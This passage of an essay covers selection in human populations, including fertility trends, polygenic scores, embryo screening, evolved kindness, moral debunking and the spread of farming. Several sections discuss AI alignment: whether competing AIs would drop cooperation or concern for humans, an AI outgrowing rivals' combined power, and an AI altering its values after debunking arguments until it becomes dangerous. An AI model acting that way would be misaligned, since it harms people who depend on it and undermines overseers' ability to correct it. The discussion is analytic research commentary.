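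This is also the model's main weakness. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object that it leaves out changes in how many children people want. They note that it implies fertility always rises in countries that have completed the shift to small families, which did not happen in developed countries over the previous half-century. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay the recovery, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. But they suspect that people are becoming better adapted to modern life, so only a new kind of change would keep pushing fertility down.

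So far the evidence favours the critics. Qazinform reports that the United Nations cut its projection of the world's population in 2100 from 11.21 billion in its 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in its 2024 edition. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women born in the same years eventually had. They found that where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded.

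None of this shows that the selection pressure is missing. World fertility fell by about 1.1 births per woman between 1990 and 2024, which could easily mask selection raising it by 0.1 to 0.4 births per generation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats low fertility as a temporary imbalance. He may be right, but it could last for many generations.

### When children leave

High fertility can also spread without genetic inheritance. If a religion encourages large families and most children keep their parents' faith, its share of the population should grow. This is a common reason to expect groups such as the Amish to become a much larger part of the population.

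Growing up in a big family does not necessarily teach children to want one. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* describes Swedish research in which people who gained an extra sibling because their mother happened to have twins had no more children than other people did. In Norway, an extra sibling led men to have more children and women to have fewer, possibly because daughters had seen how hard their mothers found it to combine work and family. If family size itself isn't passed from parents to children, the resemblance between their family sizes must come from something else, such as faith, attitudes or genes, and selection can still act on any of these.

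But children also leave. Arenberg and colleagues show that if no one joins from outside, a group shrinks when

p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters per woman and p is the share of those daughters who keep to the group's way of life. (They count only daughters to keep the model simple, so one daughter per woman is replacement level.)

| Daughters per woman | Share who must stay to keep the group the same size |
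|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

They also give an example in which people move both ways between a high-fertility group and the rest of the population. Women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters stay in it. Other women have 0.33, and a quarter of their daughters join the high-fertility group. Mothers and daughters have similar family sizes, and one group is above replacement, but the whole population eventually shrinks by about 1% per generation.

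By contrast, a group with very large families, averaging three daughters per woman, grows 2.4-fold in each generation if 80% of children stay in the group. At that rate, a group of 100,000 would number over 600 million after ten generations. Such growth depends on keeping both rates that high for two or three centuries, which may not be possible for any group.

Arenberg and colleagues doubt it, because fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. They looked at 48 mostly developing countries, with about 60% of the world's births, and found a decline in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and fertility fell in every group. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and the decline was just as large among non-religious women. The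 share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

But these categories are broad, and a small sect could behave differently. Its members may also leave at a lower rate over time. If temperament affects who leaves, and children inherit some of their temperament, the people who stay will tend to have children who are more inclined to stay. Selection would then favour loyalty to the group as well as large families, and perhaps a suspicion of outsiders that few of us would choose to spread.

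### Selection measured in DNA

Geneticists can now look for selection directly in living people. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. They gave each person a polygenic score for years of schooling, which adds up the small statistical effects of many DNA variants, and compared the scores with family records.

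Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The women also had their first child about seven months later. Early births accounted for nearly all of the difference in family size, and the link between score and family size disappeared when the researchers ignored children born to mothers aged 21 or younger. Most of the link remained among women with the same amount of education, so students putting off having children doesn't fully explain it.

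The women had 2.84 children on average, and each child gets half its DNA from its mother. Mothers therefore lowered the next generation's average score by 0.084 ÷ 2 ÷ 2.84, or 0.015 standard deviations. Fathers lowered it by another 0.010. High scorers also have children later, so fewer of their generations fit into a century. Combining these effects, Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score falls by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

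The score accounts for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. If all the relevant genes together account for 30%, and the unmeasured ones affect fertility in the same way, the true decline would be nearly three times as fast, but that is a large assumption. A direct comparison of older and younger Icelanders shows a faster fall than 0.010, partly because people with high scores live longer. The older people who survived to give a sample therefore had unusually high scores for their generation.

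British data show a similar pattern. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 people. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health generally had fewer children. Correcting for differences between the volunteers and the general population made the effects 48% larger on average, though they were still small.

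The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and people without a partner, and they reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this by two opposite effects of a higher wage. It makes children easier to afford, but it also makes time away from work more expensive. The second effect matters most to people who are poor or raising children alone. If they are right, a government that made childcare cheaper would weaken this selection, even if it didn't intend to.

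The direction of selection has changed before. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English wills in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. After industrialisation, people with higher incomes generally had smaller families. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* finds that variants now linked to longer schooling became more common over the long term, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. Before schools existed, selection must have favoured these variants for some other effect.

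Genetic change of this kind is slow compared with changes in how people live. Kong and colleagues calculate that the measured decline would lower average IQ by 0.04 points per decade, or by 0.3 if the other genes involved follow the same pattern. Between 1932 and 1978, IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade, ten times the larger estimate, which many researchers attribute to social and technological change. A genetic trend could still matter over many centuries, but only if the conditions behind it stayed the same, and they have already reversed once since the Industrial Revolution.

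### Could parents choose instead?

Embryo screening could act much faster. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and can test a few cells from each embryo before transferring one to the womb. Some companies already offer parents polygenic scores to help them choose an embryo.

Siblings differ on such a score about 70% as much as unrelated people do, so the best of five embryos averages about 0.8 standard deviations above a randomly chosen one. In Iceland, selection lowers the average schooling score by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Parents would cancel this decline if 4% of them chose the highest-scoring of five embryos, and would reverse about 800 years of it if they all did so once.

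The children would change much less than their scores. If a score explains 3.74% of the variation in schooling, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations in that score predicts about half a year of extra schooling. Even that is probably too high, because the score partly reflects the effect of educated parents on the home, and embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home.

Embryo screening would redirect selection by letting parents choose, as dog breeders do. But if parents' views about children and politics affect which embryos they pick, selection has already influenced the choice. Collins and Page cite an American study in which the heritability of people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. PsyPost's *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds* quotes the evolutionary demographer Martin Fieder as saying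 that political orientation is heritable too, and that family size differs across the political spectrum.

The choice still has value, because a parent who has thought carefully about a child's health is doing something that blind selection can't. The greater difficulty is that no one would control which couples' standards spread, even though each couple chose among its own embryos. Suppose some parents screen for traits linked to long education and have 1.5 children each, while others screen for traits linked to wanting a big family and have three. Unless outsiders copy the first group, its standards will become rarer in each generation.

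### Are people aligned with genetic fitness?

Writers on AI have debated what birth control implies for AI training. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some measured behaviour, and they worry that the system will end up with a different goal. Evolution "trained" humans on genetic fitness, so the human case might indicate how such training turns out.

The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. One of its pages, *A lot of people want kids*, argues that natural selection did badly at making people want to spread their genes. People compete for promotions and places at famous universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. The page also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with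 other molecules, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. It predicts that parents would be delighted, which would mean that they care about their children and hardly at all about their genes.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a blog post, takes the opposite view. It measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and on that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. It argues that if intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out. It also notes that some people consciously want many descendants, and that their genes would become more common if everyone else failed to reproduce.

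The post measures a gene's success by its total number of copies, while a critic in the comments replies that selection favours genes that increase their share relative to rivals. Growth from a few million people to eight billion multiplies competing versions of a gene alike, so it isn't evidence that any of them gained an advantage. The post's author answers that selection also acts between groups and species. That is true, but selection within a species still favours genes that increase their share, whatever the total number of copies.

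They also disagree about whether to judge the outcome or the motive. A large population shows that human desires have led to a lot of reproduction under the conditions so far. It isn't evidence that people want to reproduce, or that they will keep doing so once technology lets them satisfy their desires in other ways. On motive, the If Anyone Builds It page has the better argument, since hardly anyone arranges their life to maximise descendants, even when they know how.

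The post is right that selection can respond, and the breeder's equation describes how. If the conditions held for long enough, selection could produce people who want more children than we do. But it would spread a wish for children, or carelessness about contraception, rather than a wish to copy DNA. Those descendants might accept the DNA-free treatment as gladly as anyone, and selection on human genes would then end in their families. If the new molecules also varied and passed from parent to child, selection would start again on those molecules.

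## Kindness and moral beliefs as products of selection

Kindness is harder to explain by selection than a wish for children. Someone who shares food with a stranger gives up a little fitness and raises the stranger's, and in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperators declined until none were left. But people do look after one another, probably in large part because of selection. If so, competition among AI systems might produce kindness too, without anyone choosing it. This explanation can also make kindness look suspect, since it suggests that people think kindness is good only because thinking so helped their ancestors spread.

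### How helping others can pay

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative:

r × b > c

Here c is what the helper loses and b is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring. The relatedness r is the chance that the two share a gene through recent common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring of its own so that a relative can raise three more. If the relative is a full sibling, rb is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so genes for such help spread. If the relative is a half-sibling, rb is only 0.75, so genes for such help die out.

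Unrelated individuals can gain by helping each other if they are likely to meet again. Suppose each partner can do a favour at every meeting that lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Reciprocators play "tit-for-tat", which means they help at the first meeting and then copy their partner's last move. Two reciprocators each gain 2 per meeting. A cheat who never helps gets 3 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and nothing afterwards.

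| Chance of meeting again | Average number of meetings | Gain to each of two reciprocators | Gain to a cheat who meets a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 3 |

Reciprocators do better than a cheat among them when the chance of meeting again is greater than c ÷ b, which is one-third here. But that only explains why cooperation lasts once it is common. A reciprocator who meets a cheat loses 1, so a few reciprocators among many cheats may do badly. If the chance of meeting again is 50%, reciprocators gain ground only when they make up more than half the population. If it is 90%, about 6% is enough.

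Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental refusal can set off a long series of retaliations. After a partner refuses, a more generous strategy still helps that partner about two-thirds of the time, given these costs and benefits. Selection can therefore favour strategies that forgive some refusals.

Reputation extends cooperation to people who may never meet again, because a third person may repay the favour. In a simple model, this works if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds c ÷ b, again one-third in this example. Experiments have found that people who help more are more likely to receive help.

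People can also choose their partners. If more than half of all pairings in the earlier prisoner's dilemma matched players of the same type, and the rest were random, cooperators would leave more successors than defectors no matter how common each type was. Competition between groups can also favour cooperation. In one model with groups of up to 20 members, helping others spreads if the recipient gains three times what the helper loses and there are more than ten groups, provided that selection is weak and groups seldom split.

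People act on affection, gratitude and anger, as they do on the taste for sugar, without working out whether it benefits them. Where people can choose their friends, someone who is sincerely loyal may do better than someone who is good at calculating their own advantage, because others would rather not rely on a friend who helps only when it benefits them. Competition between genes can therefore produce kindness that isn't selfish.

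### Could AI societies develop similar values?

In a December 2025 talk in San Diego (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), the AI researcher Beren Millidge responds to a fear from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", that AIs will copy themselves and compete until they lose every value that doesn't help them spread. Millidge replies that human values also came from harsh competition. He argues that friendship gave people allies in times of trouble, curiosity helped them learn, and anger led them to punish cheats. He even defends envy, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

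Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, justice and, much later, liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. Millidge thinks AIs might invent something similar, because cooperation is a good strategy for many kinds of agent and has evolved many times. But he lists six conditions for cooperation to evolve and doubts that AIs will meet all of them.

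| Condition | Why it matters | How AI societies might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can unite against a bully | One AI becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides can profit from cooperating | AIs with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
| Means against defection | Many values exist to discourage cheating | AIs read one another's minds, so cheating and the values that oppose it both disappear |
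| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward past kindness | AIs merge or split, so it is unclear who earned a reputation |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate | Failure is unlikely, since AIs could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on rules such as "don't steal" | AIs calculate in each case whether stealing pays |

A world without deceit would have less use for anger and suspicion, and Millidge says losing some human values in this way may be good. AIs might also have longer memories than people, so a cheat could not count on others to forget.

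Unequal power is more worrying. Millidge distinguishes an AI that is more powerful than any other from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. An AI with 30% of the world's computing power would be stronger than any of seven rivals with 10% each, but the rivals could still stop it by acting together. Four such rivals would probably fail to stop an AI with 60%, even together.

The condition about computation may be the hardest to meet. Millidge describes moral rules as rough summaries of what is usually beneficial, which agents need because they can't calculate the best action in every case. One commenter on the transcript objects that dropping a habit that is no longer useful takes little intelligence. People switch appointment calendars when they find a better one, but evolution made them care about their friends for their own sake. An AI that had merely learned that cooperation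 is useful might betray an ally as soon as betrayal became more useful.

Partner choice weakens this objection a little. If AIs can inspect one another, they may prefer partners that won't cheat even when they would gain from it. But a fixed rule against cheating would reassure them just as much as affection would, so they might form a very honest society without friendship.

Another commenter doubts that evolution had to give even humans the values they have, and says it could have produced other tool-using social animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Millidge's argument shows that harsh competition doesn't always destroy values, since human values survived it, but gives much less reason to expect the same values to emerge again.

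### Why kindness might leave out the weak

Even if AIs treated one another well, they might not treat people well. Reciprocity works only if both sides have something to offer. Suppose an AI uses 1 unit of resources to help a person, and the most that person can do in return is worth 0.5 units to the AI. The AI will always lose by helping, even if they are certain to meet again. Reputation gives the AI a reason to help only if other AIs care how people are treated.

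A third commenter asks whether competition has produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and points to what humans have done to other beings on the planet. Another compares a society of AIs to a world containing only corporations, and argues that such a world would be dead even though corporations have reputations and make agreements. In what appears to be his own reply, Millidge concedes that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans" and need not lead to values we would consider good.

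People sometimes care for those who can't repay them, including babies and pets. This may be because selection made us tender towards human infants, and other small, helpless creatures easily trigger the same feeling. But AIs do not raise helpless young, so they would need some other reason to care about us.

Millidge tentatively suggests that developers could give good values to as many AIs as possible, so that the majority would unite against any that threatened people. The AIs need not have identical values, as long as those they share are good enough for humans. Millidge also suggests that people might connect their brains to computers to take part in AI society directly. The first suggestion, at least, relies on developers to put concern for humans into AIs at the start. Competition would then only have to leave that concern in place, which is easier than producing it but still not easy.

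### Does an evolved origin discredit a value?

We can explain why people hold a belief without settling whether they are right to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates these questions but notes that they may be connected. Sometimes an explanation does undermine a belief. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia, but the person no longer has any reason to hold it.

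Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as a pill of this kind. The best known is the philosopher Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma". Its target is moral realism, the view that some things are good or wrong independently of what anyone thinks or feels, even after careful reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues roughly as follows:

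1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If moral realism is correct, either this influence had nothing to do with the moral truth, or it led our ancestors towards the truth.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, most of our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, unless we have been extremely lucky.
4. If it led our ancestors towards the truth, knowing the truth must have helped them survive and reproduce. But there is a better scientific explanation of why people hold the values they do.
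5. Realists therefore have no good account of how selection is related to moral truth.

For the first step, Street compares common human values with their opposites. Almost everywhere, people think they should look after their children and repay those who help them. Hardly anyone thinks a favour is a reason to harm the person who did it. Chimpanzees also seem moved to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel they ought to kill another male's young, and our considered moral judgements would probably be different too.

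Street argues that people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, not ready-made moral beliefs. Selection acted on these tendencies, which later influenced the judgements people made with language and reflection. She accepts that culture and reasoning also influence moral beliefs.

To illustrate the third step, she imagines setting out for Bermuda but letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could then get there only by luck.

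The fourth step is the most contested. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive, but it is much less clear how noticing a moral truth would help, if moral truths can't physically harm anyone. Street's alternative, the "adaptive link" account, is that moral feelings spread because of what they led people to do. Parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of those children survived. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It also covers the common tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. Many people now think that tendency is mistaken, so a realist can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors noticed it was right.

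### Replies to the dilemma

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that selection led people towards moral truths, and argues that the three main objections fail. The idea is less mysterious if moral facts are ordinary facts, such as facts about what helps people to live well, because selection could certainly have made people notice some of those. Street thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because a realist still has to explain how people with evolved values could tell which ordinary facts are the moral ones.

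Other realists start by assuming that a particular thing, such as pain, really is bad. Selection made animals dislike the sensations that go with injury, so it would have given them a mostly correct view of pain, even though the badness of pain did not cause this. Street replies that a sensation is painful partly because we want it to stop. If a drug made a patient enjoy the feeling of a broken leg, it would be odd to insist that the feeling was still bad for him. So the badness of pain seems to depend on an attitude, which realists deny.

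Realists can answer that they have only claimed that moral truths are independent of our beliefs about what is good, not of raw feelings such as pain and pleasure. This view is reasonable, but it requires us to assume at least one moral truth before we can check whether evolution distorted our moral beliefs.

Street herself rejects realism. She holds that what is valuable depends on our own attitudes, and that a value is correct if we would keep it after learning the relevant facts and testing it against our other values. On this view, the overlap between evolved and correct values is no coincidence, because correctness depends on the attitudes we start with, which selection helped to shape. People can still have mistaken values. For example, someone who looks down on foreigners is wrong to do so if he would stop after thinking it through.

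This avoids the dilemma, but it means that if Street's lion-like people reflected carefully and still approved of killing infants, she could not say that they had overlooked some fact about value. We could still condemn the killing by our own standards and try to prevent it.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* also questions the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas raises a related problem in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020). According to a popular theory, people have a taboo against incest because they evolved to find those they grew up with sexually unappealing. Cofnas points out that the instinct concerns childhood companions, while the taboo concerns siblings. The instinct also affects only a person's own behaviour, but the taboo forbids everyone.

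Street makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary story being roughly right, so these doubts weaken it without refuting it. If it succeeds, realists can't explain why our values would match independent moral truths, but that wouldn't mean we should stop caring about our children. On Street's view, an evolved value that we still hold after reflection is as good as any other.

### What debunking means for the values given to AI

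The dispute could have practical consequences if developers try to give AI systems the right values. Dale and Saad distinguish global debunking arguments, which target all moral values, from local ones, which target particular values such as favouring our own species. If a global argument were right, and we had no way to correct our values, we would have no suitable values to give an AI. Telling it to find and follow the true moral theory would not help, because the decision to give that instruction is itself a value judgement, which the same argument would undermine.

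Local arguments are more plausible and could be more useful. If the only reason people think digital minds don't matter is that our ancestors never had a chance to cooperate with any, that would be grounds to question the belief.

Evolutionary explanations can undermine moral beliefs even if we give up moral realism. Suppose the right values are the ones people would keep if they knew all the facts. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after learning how it evolved. In that case, the evolutionary facts count against the belief even on a view like Street's.

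An AI could also come across debunking arguments and change its values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments. A capable system with internet access would probably find them, or might notice what was missing and conclude that its makers had something to hide. Training it to accept some of these arguments is risky too. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species as a relic of tribal life might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family for the same reason. It could also apply the reasoning to its own values, which came from humans who often try to influence others for reasons unrelated to truth.

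Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good one wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous. They would also want people to be able to correct the AI's mistakes later.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. In their toy example, three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, are trained to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Testers would show the copies invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The parliament would pass the test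 if at least one copy voted no.

This would guard against an argument that persuades only some of the members. It would help less against faults they all share, and three copies of one model may share many. Dale and Saad accept that it also suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway.

### Can reflection make values chosen?

Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by saying that humans alone can rebel against the selfish replicators. He thought we can do this because we, unlike genes, can foresee the long-term results of our actions. People who use contraception show that defiance is possible. But anyone who rebels needs a reason, which has to come from values they already have.

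Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), suggested that reasoning could extend people's concern for others further than selection did. People began by caring for their families and tribes, but anyone who defends their conduct to others has to give reasons that those others could accept. "It's good for me" is not such a reason, and once we start to look for impartial reasons, there is no obvious place to stop. In a later paper, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that debunking arguments undermine most of our common moral beliefs, but not the principle of universal benevolence, under which we should promote the welfare of all sentient beings impartially.

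Universal benevolence is an odd thing for selection to produce. In Hamilton's terms, it requires us to help whenever b is greater than c, as if our relatedness to everyone were 1. But Cofnas offers a plausible story of how it could have evolved, and he argues that evolutionary accounts of other moral beliefs are also only stories about how they could have arisen. If such stories are enough to debunk a belief, his debunks universal benevolence too, and if they aren't, the beliefs that Singer wants to reject also survive.

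Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) argues that human moral psychology is flexible and responds to people's circumstances. People tend to become suspicious of outsiders who bring disease or raids, but can extend their concern more widely in safer conditions. Cofnas agrees that empathy is easier in societies that are richer and better at suppressing violence. He adds that many people turn to liberal values out of self-interest, and concludes that the spread of these values isn't good evidence that people have discovered a moral truth.

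If concern for outsiders depends on safety, argument alone won't preserve it. People who want to keep this value also have to preserve the conditions that make it easy to hold, such as peace, public health and enough to eat. Fierce competition could weaken the value by destroying those conditions, even if nobody is argued out of it.

### When the faculties used to choose also evolved

Street objects to the hope that reflection could free us from evolution. She argues that we can judge a value only by using other values, so if selection distorted all of them, the values we judge with are distorted too.

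Reflection can reveal that someone's contempt for foreigners conflicts with their sense of fairness, or rests on a false belief about them. But it can't reveal an error that affects every human value equally. Similarly, a ship's crew can tell that something is wrong if their three clocks disagree, and can find out whether one has stopped, but they can't discover by comparing the clocks that all three are ten minutes slow.

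The influence of selection on our moral beliefs is worrying for a realist, who thinks there are moral truths that all of us might miss. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Morality and evolutionary biology*, replies that debunkers overestimate how far evolution has influenced moral beliefs and underestimate how far people can reason independently of it. An antirealist thinks there are no moral truths independent of what people value, so careful reflection from the values we happen to have is all that anyone could ask for.

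Either way, the objection sets too high a standard for choice, since people can only reflect with brains that evolved. The origin of a faculty doesn't determine every conclusion people reach with it. Selection never favoured proofs about prime numbers, but people learned to produce them with brains that evolved to solve more practical problems.

Past human choices may also have shaped our moral faculties. Cofnas draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that majorities in early human bands united to impose rules and punish those who broke them, which over many generations favoured people with a conscience. If Boehm is right, people redirected selection on their own kind, somewhat as breeders do with dogs, long before they understood it. Cofnas thinks these rule-makers probably had no insight into independent moral truths, but they had aims, such as protecting themselves from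 bullies.

A value that people have chosen can still die out unless persuasion keeps offsetting selection against it. The amount of persuasion needed depends on how much the value reduces its holders' number of successors. Suppose half of a population holds a generous value and has 5% fewer successors than everyone else as a result. Keeping the share at 50% would require persuading 2.5% of the children in other families each generation, which seems manageable. If the value left its holders with 50% fewer successors, that would require persuading a quarter of those children.

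## The spread of farming and the values that came with it

Persuasion can keep a value alive inside a community, but a community that loses its land to a competing one may lose its way of life whatever its members believe. The spread of farming is the main historical example. According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming arose independently at least six to ten times in about the past 12,000 years and spread to many cultures, though some later went back to foraging.

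Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses farming to show how competition can produce an outcome that no one controls. Farming gets more food from a given area than foraging does, so it supports more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. This happened even though early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers.

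The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to agree on a policy for the whole world. If competition causes a similar change again, the result would be what he calls an evolutionary future, one that almost no one would have chosen. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he admits that no memoirs survive from the period and describes his story only as a "plausible big picture account".

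### Was farming a worse way to live?

Skeletons from many regions show that the first farmers were smaller and sicker than foragers. The economist Samuel Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), points out that this doesn't prove farming was a poor way to get food, because people who live close to one another and to their animals catch more diseases, however well they eat. Skeletons can also be misleading. Many illnesses mark bone only if the sufferer survives for a long time, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to someone who died quickly.

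Bowles (2011) therefore looked at work instead of bones. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, he estimated how much food people get for an hour's labour, using records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools and plenty of land. He counted the time farmers spend processing grain, and allowed for seed and storage losses. Farmers got 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foragers 1,662. A family that needs 10,000 kilocalories a day would have to work 9.6 hours at the farmers' rate and 6.0 at the foragers' rate.

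Most of the flaws in these data bias the comparison towards farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers had, while recent foragers have lost most of the richest coasts and riverbanks. But there are few foraging cases and they differ widely. The gap was clearly significant in one statistical test but only marginally so in another. Bowles fairly concludes that the evidence doesn't support the idea that the first farmers were more productive.

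Farming could still begin because a family deciding whether to plant a few seeds compares planting with its least rewarding hour of foraging, not its average one. If that hour brings in 700 kilocalories, an hour of planting that brings in 1,000 is worthwhile. But a family that already farms most of the time has kept only its most rewarding foraging, so the same comparison should stop it from giving up foraging altogether.

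Bowles explains the last step by competition between groups. Farmers moved around less, which made children easier to raise. Their stores and herds were worth stealing, so they had reason to arm themselves, and their weapons and growing numbers helped them take their neighbours' land. On this account, individual families did choose to farm, but farming spread across the world without anyone choosing that outcome.

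### Did farmers multiply faster?

In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly found that the population of foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew about as fast as European populations that were farming or taking up farming. If farmers replaced foragers by outnumbering them, we might expect farming populations to have grown faster. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each period is a rough guide to population. Using 7,900 dates from the two states, they found that the foraging population grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, which doubles it every 1,700 years.

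Zahid and his co-authors infer that the climate, or something in human biology, set the long-run population growth rate everywhere. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016), the anthropologist Robert Bettinger writes that population growth is perhaps the most telling measure of evolutionary success. By that measure, foragers did as well as farmers.

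In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, however, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found faster population growth after farming arrived. They used the proportion of young people's skeletons in cemeteries as a sign of the birth rate, and European radiocarbon dates showed the same pattern. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports an estimate that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10.

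Births could have risen this much with little long-run growth if deaths rose too. In a population that hardly grows, about two of each woman's children survive to become parents. That is 44% of children if women have 4.5 each, and 20% if they have ten. If the Levant estimate is right, farming mothers eventually lost a much larger share of their children. Zahid and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.04 births per woman, with no change in deaths, would have doubled the growth rate, so birth and death rates must have stayed nearly equal.

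It is also unclear what the radiocarbon dates measure. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020), Tallavaara and Jørgensen note that anthropologists have seen forager populations grow by 1% to 3% a year. At 1%, a hundred people would become billions within 2,000 years, so periods of fast growth must alternate with crashes. Old tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland show this pattern, with falls that coincided with war or hunger.

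Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, then drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it. The dates smoothed away the cycles and showed only the average population, which depended on how much food the environment could provide.

If they are right, the figure of 0.04% measures how fast the limit on population rose, but Assadi's account depends on how high the limit was. The model in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) starts with foragers at a twentieth of the farmers' density. If both groups then grew by 0.04% a year, farmers would still outnumber foragers by twenty to one on an equal area a thousand years later. The foragers of Wyoming also never met the farmers of Europe, so the similar growth rates are weak evidence about what happened where foragers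 and farmers competed.

### Replacement or conversion

Ancient DNA gives better evidence about whether European foragers learned to farm from their neighbours. If most had, their genes would have remained common. LaPolice and colleagues simulated the spread of farming and compared the results with DNA from 618 people who lived in Europe between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. In the simulation that fitted best, only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager to farming each year, and the two groups seldom had children together.

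Farming advanced across Europe by about a kilometre a year, mostly because farmers moved into new land. Foragers learning to farm added only about 0.5% to that speed. A person who lived to 50 would have seen the frontier move about 50 kilometres, hardly enough to notice that foraging was disappearing from a continent.

DNA shows who left descendants, but not why others left so few. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three regions.

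| Region | Average years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Average years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 | 523 |

The model's rate at which competition removes foragers combines killing, disease, the loss of hunting grounds and moving elsewhere. The figures are also rough, since each region supplied only 58 to 102 dates. In more than half of the Danish runs, some foragers remained at the end of the period. To save computing time, the researchers considered only outcomes in which farmers survived in the long term, so their results can't show that farmers were bound to win.

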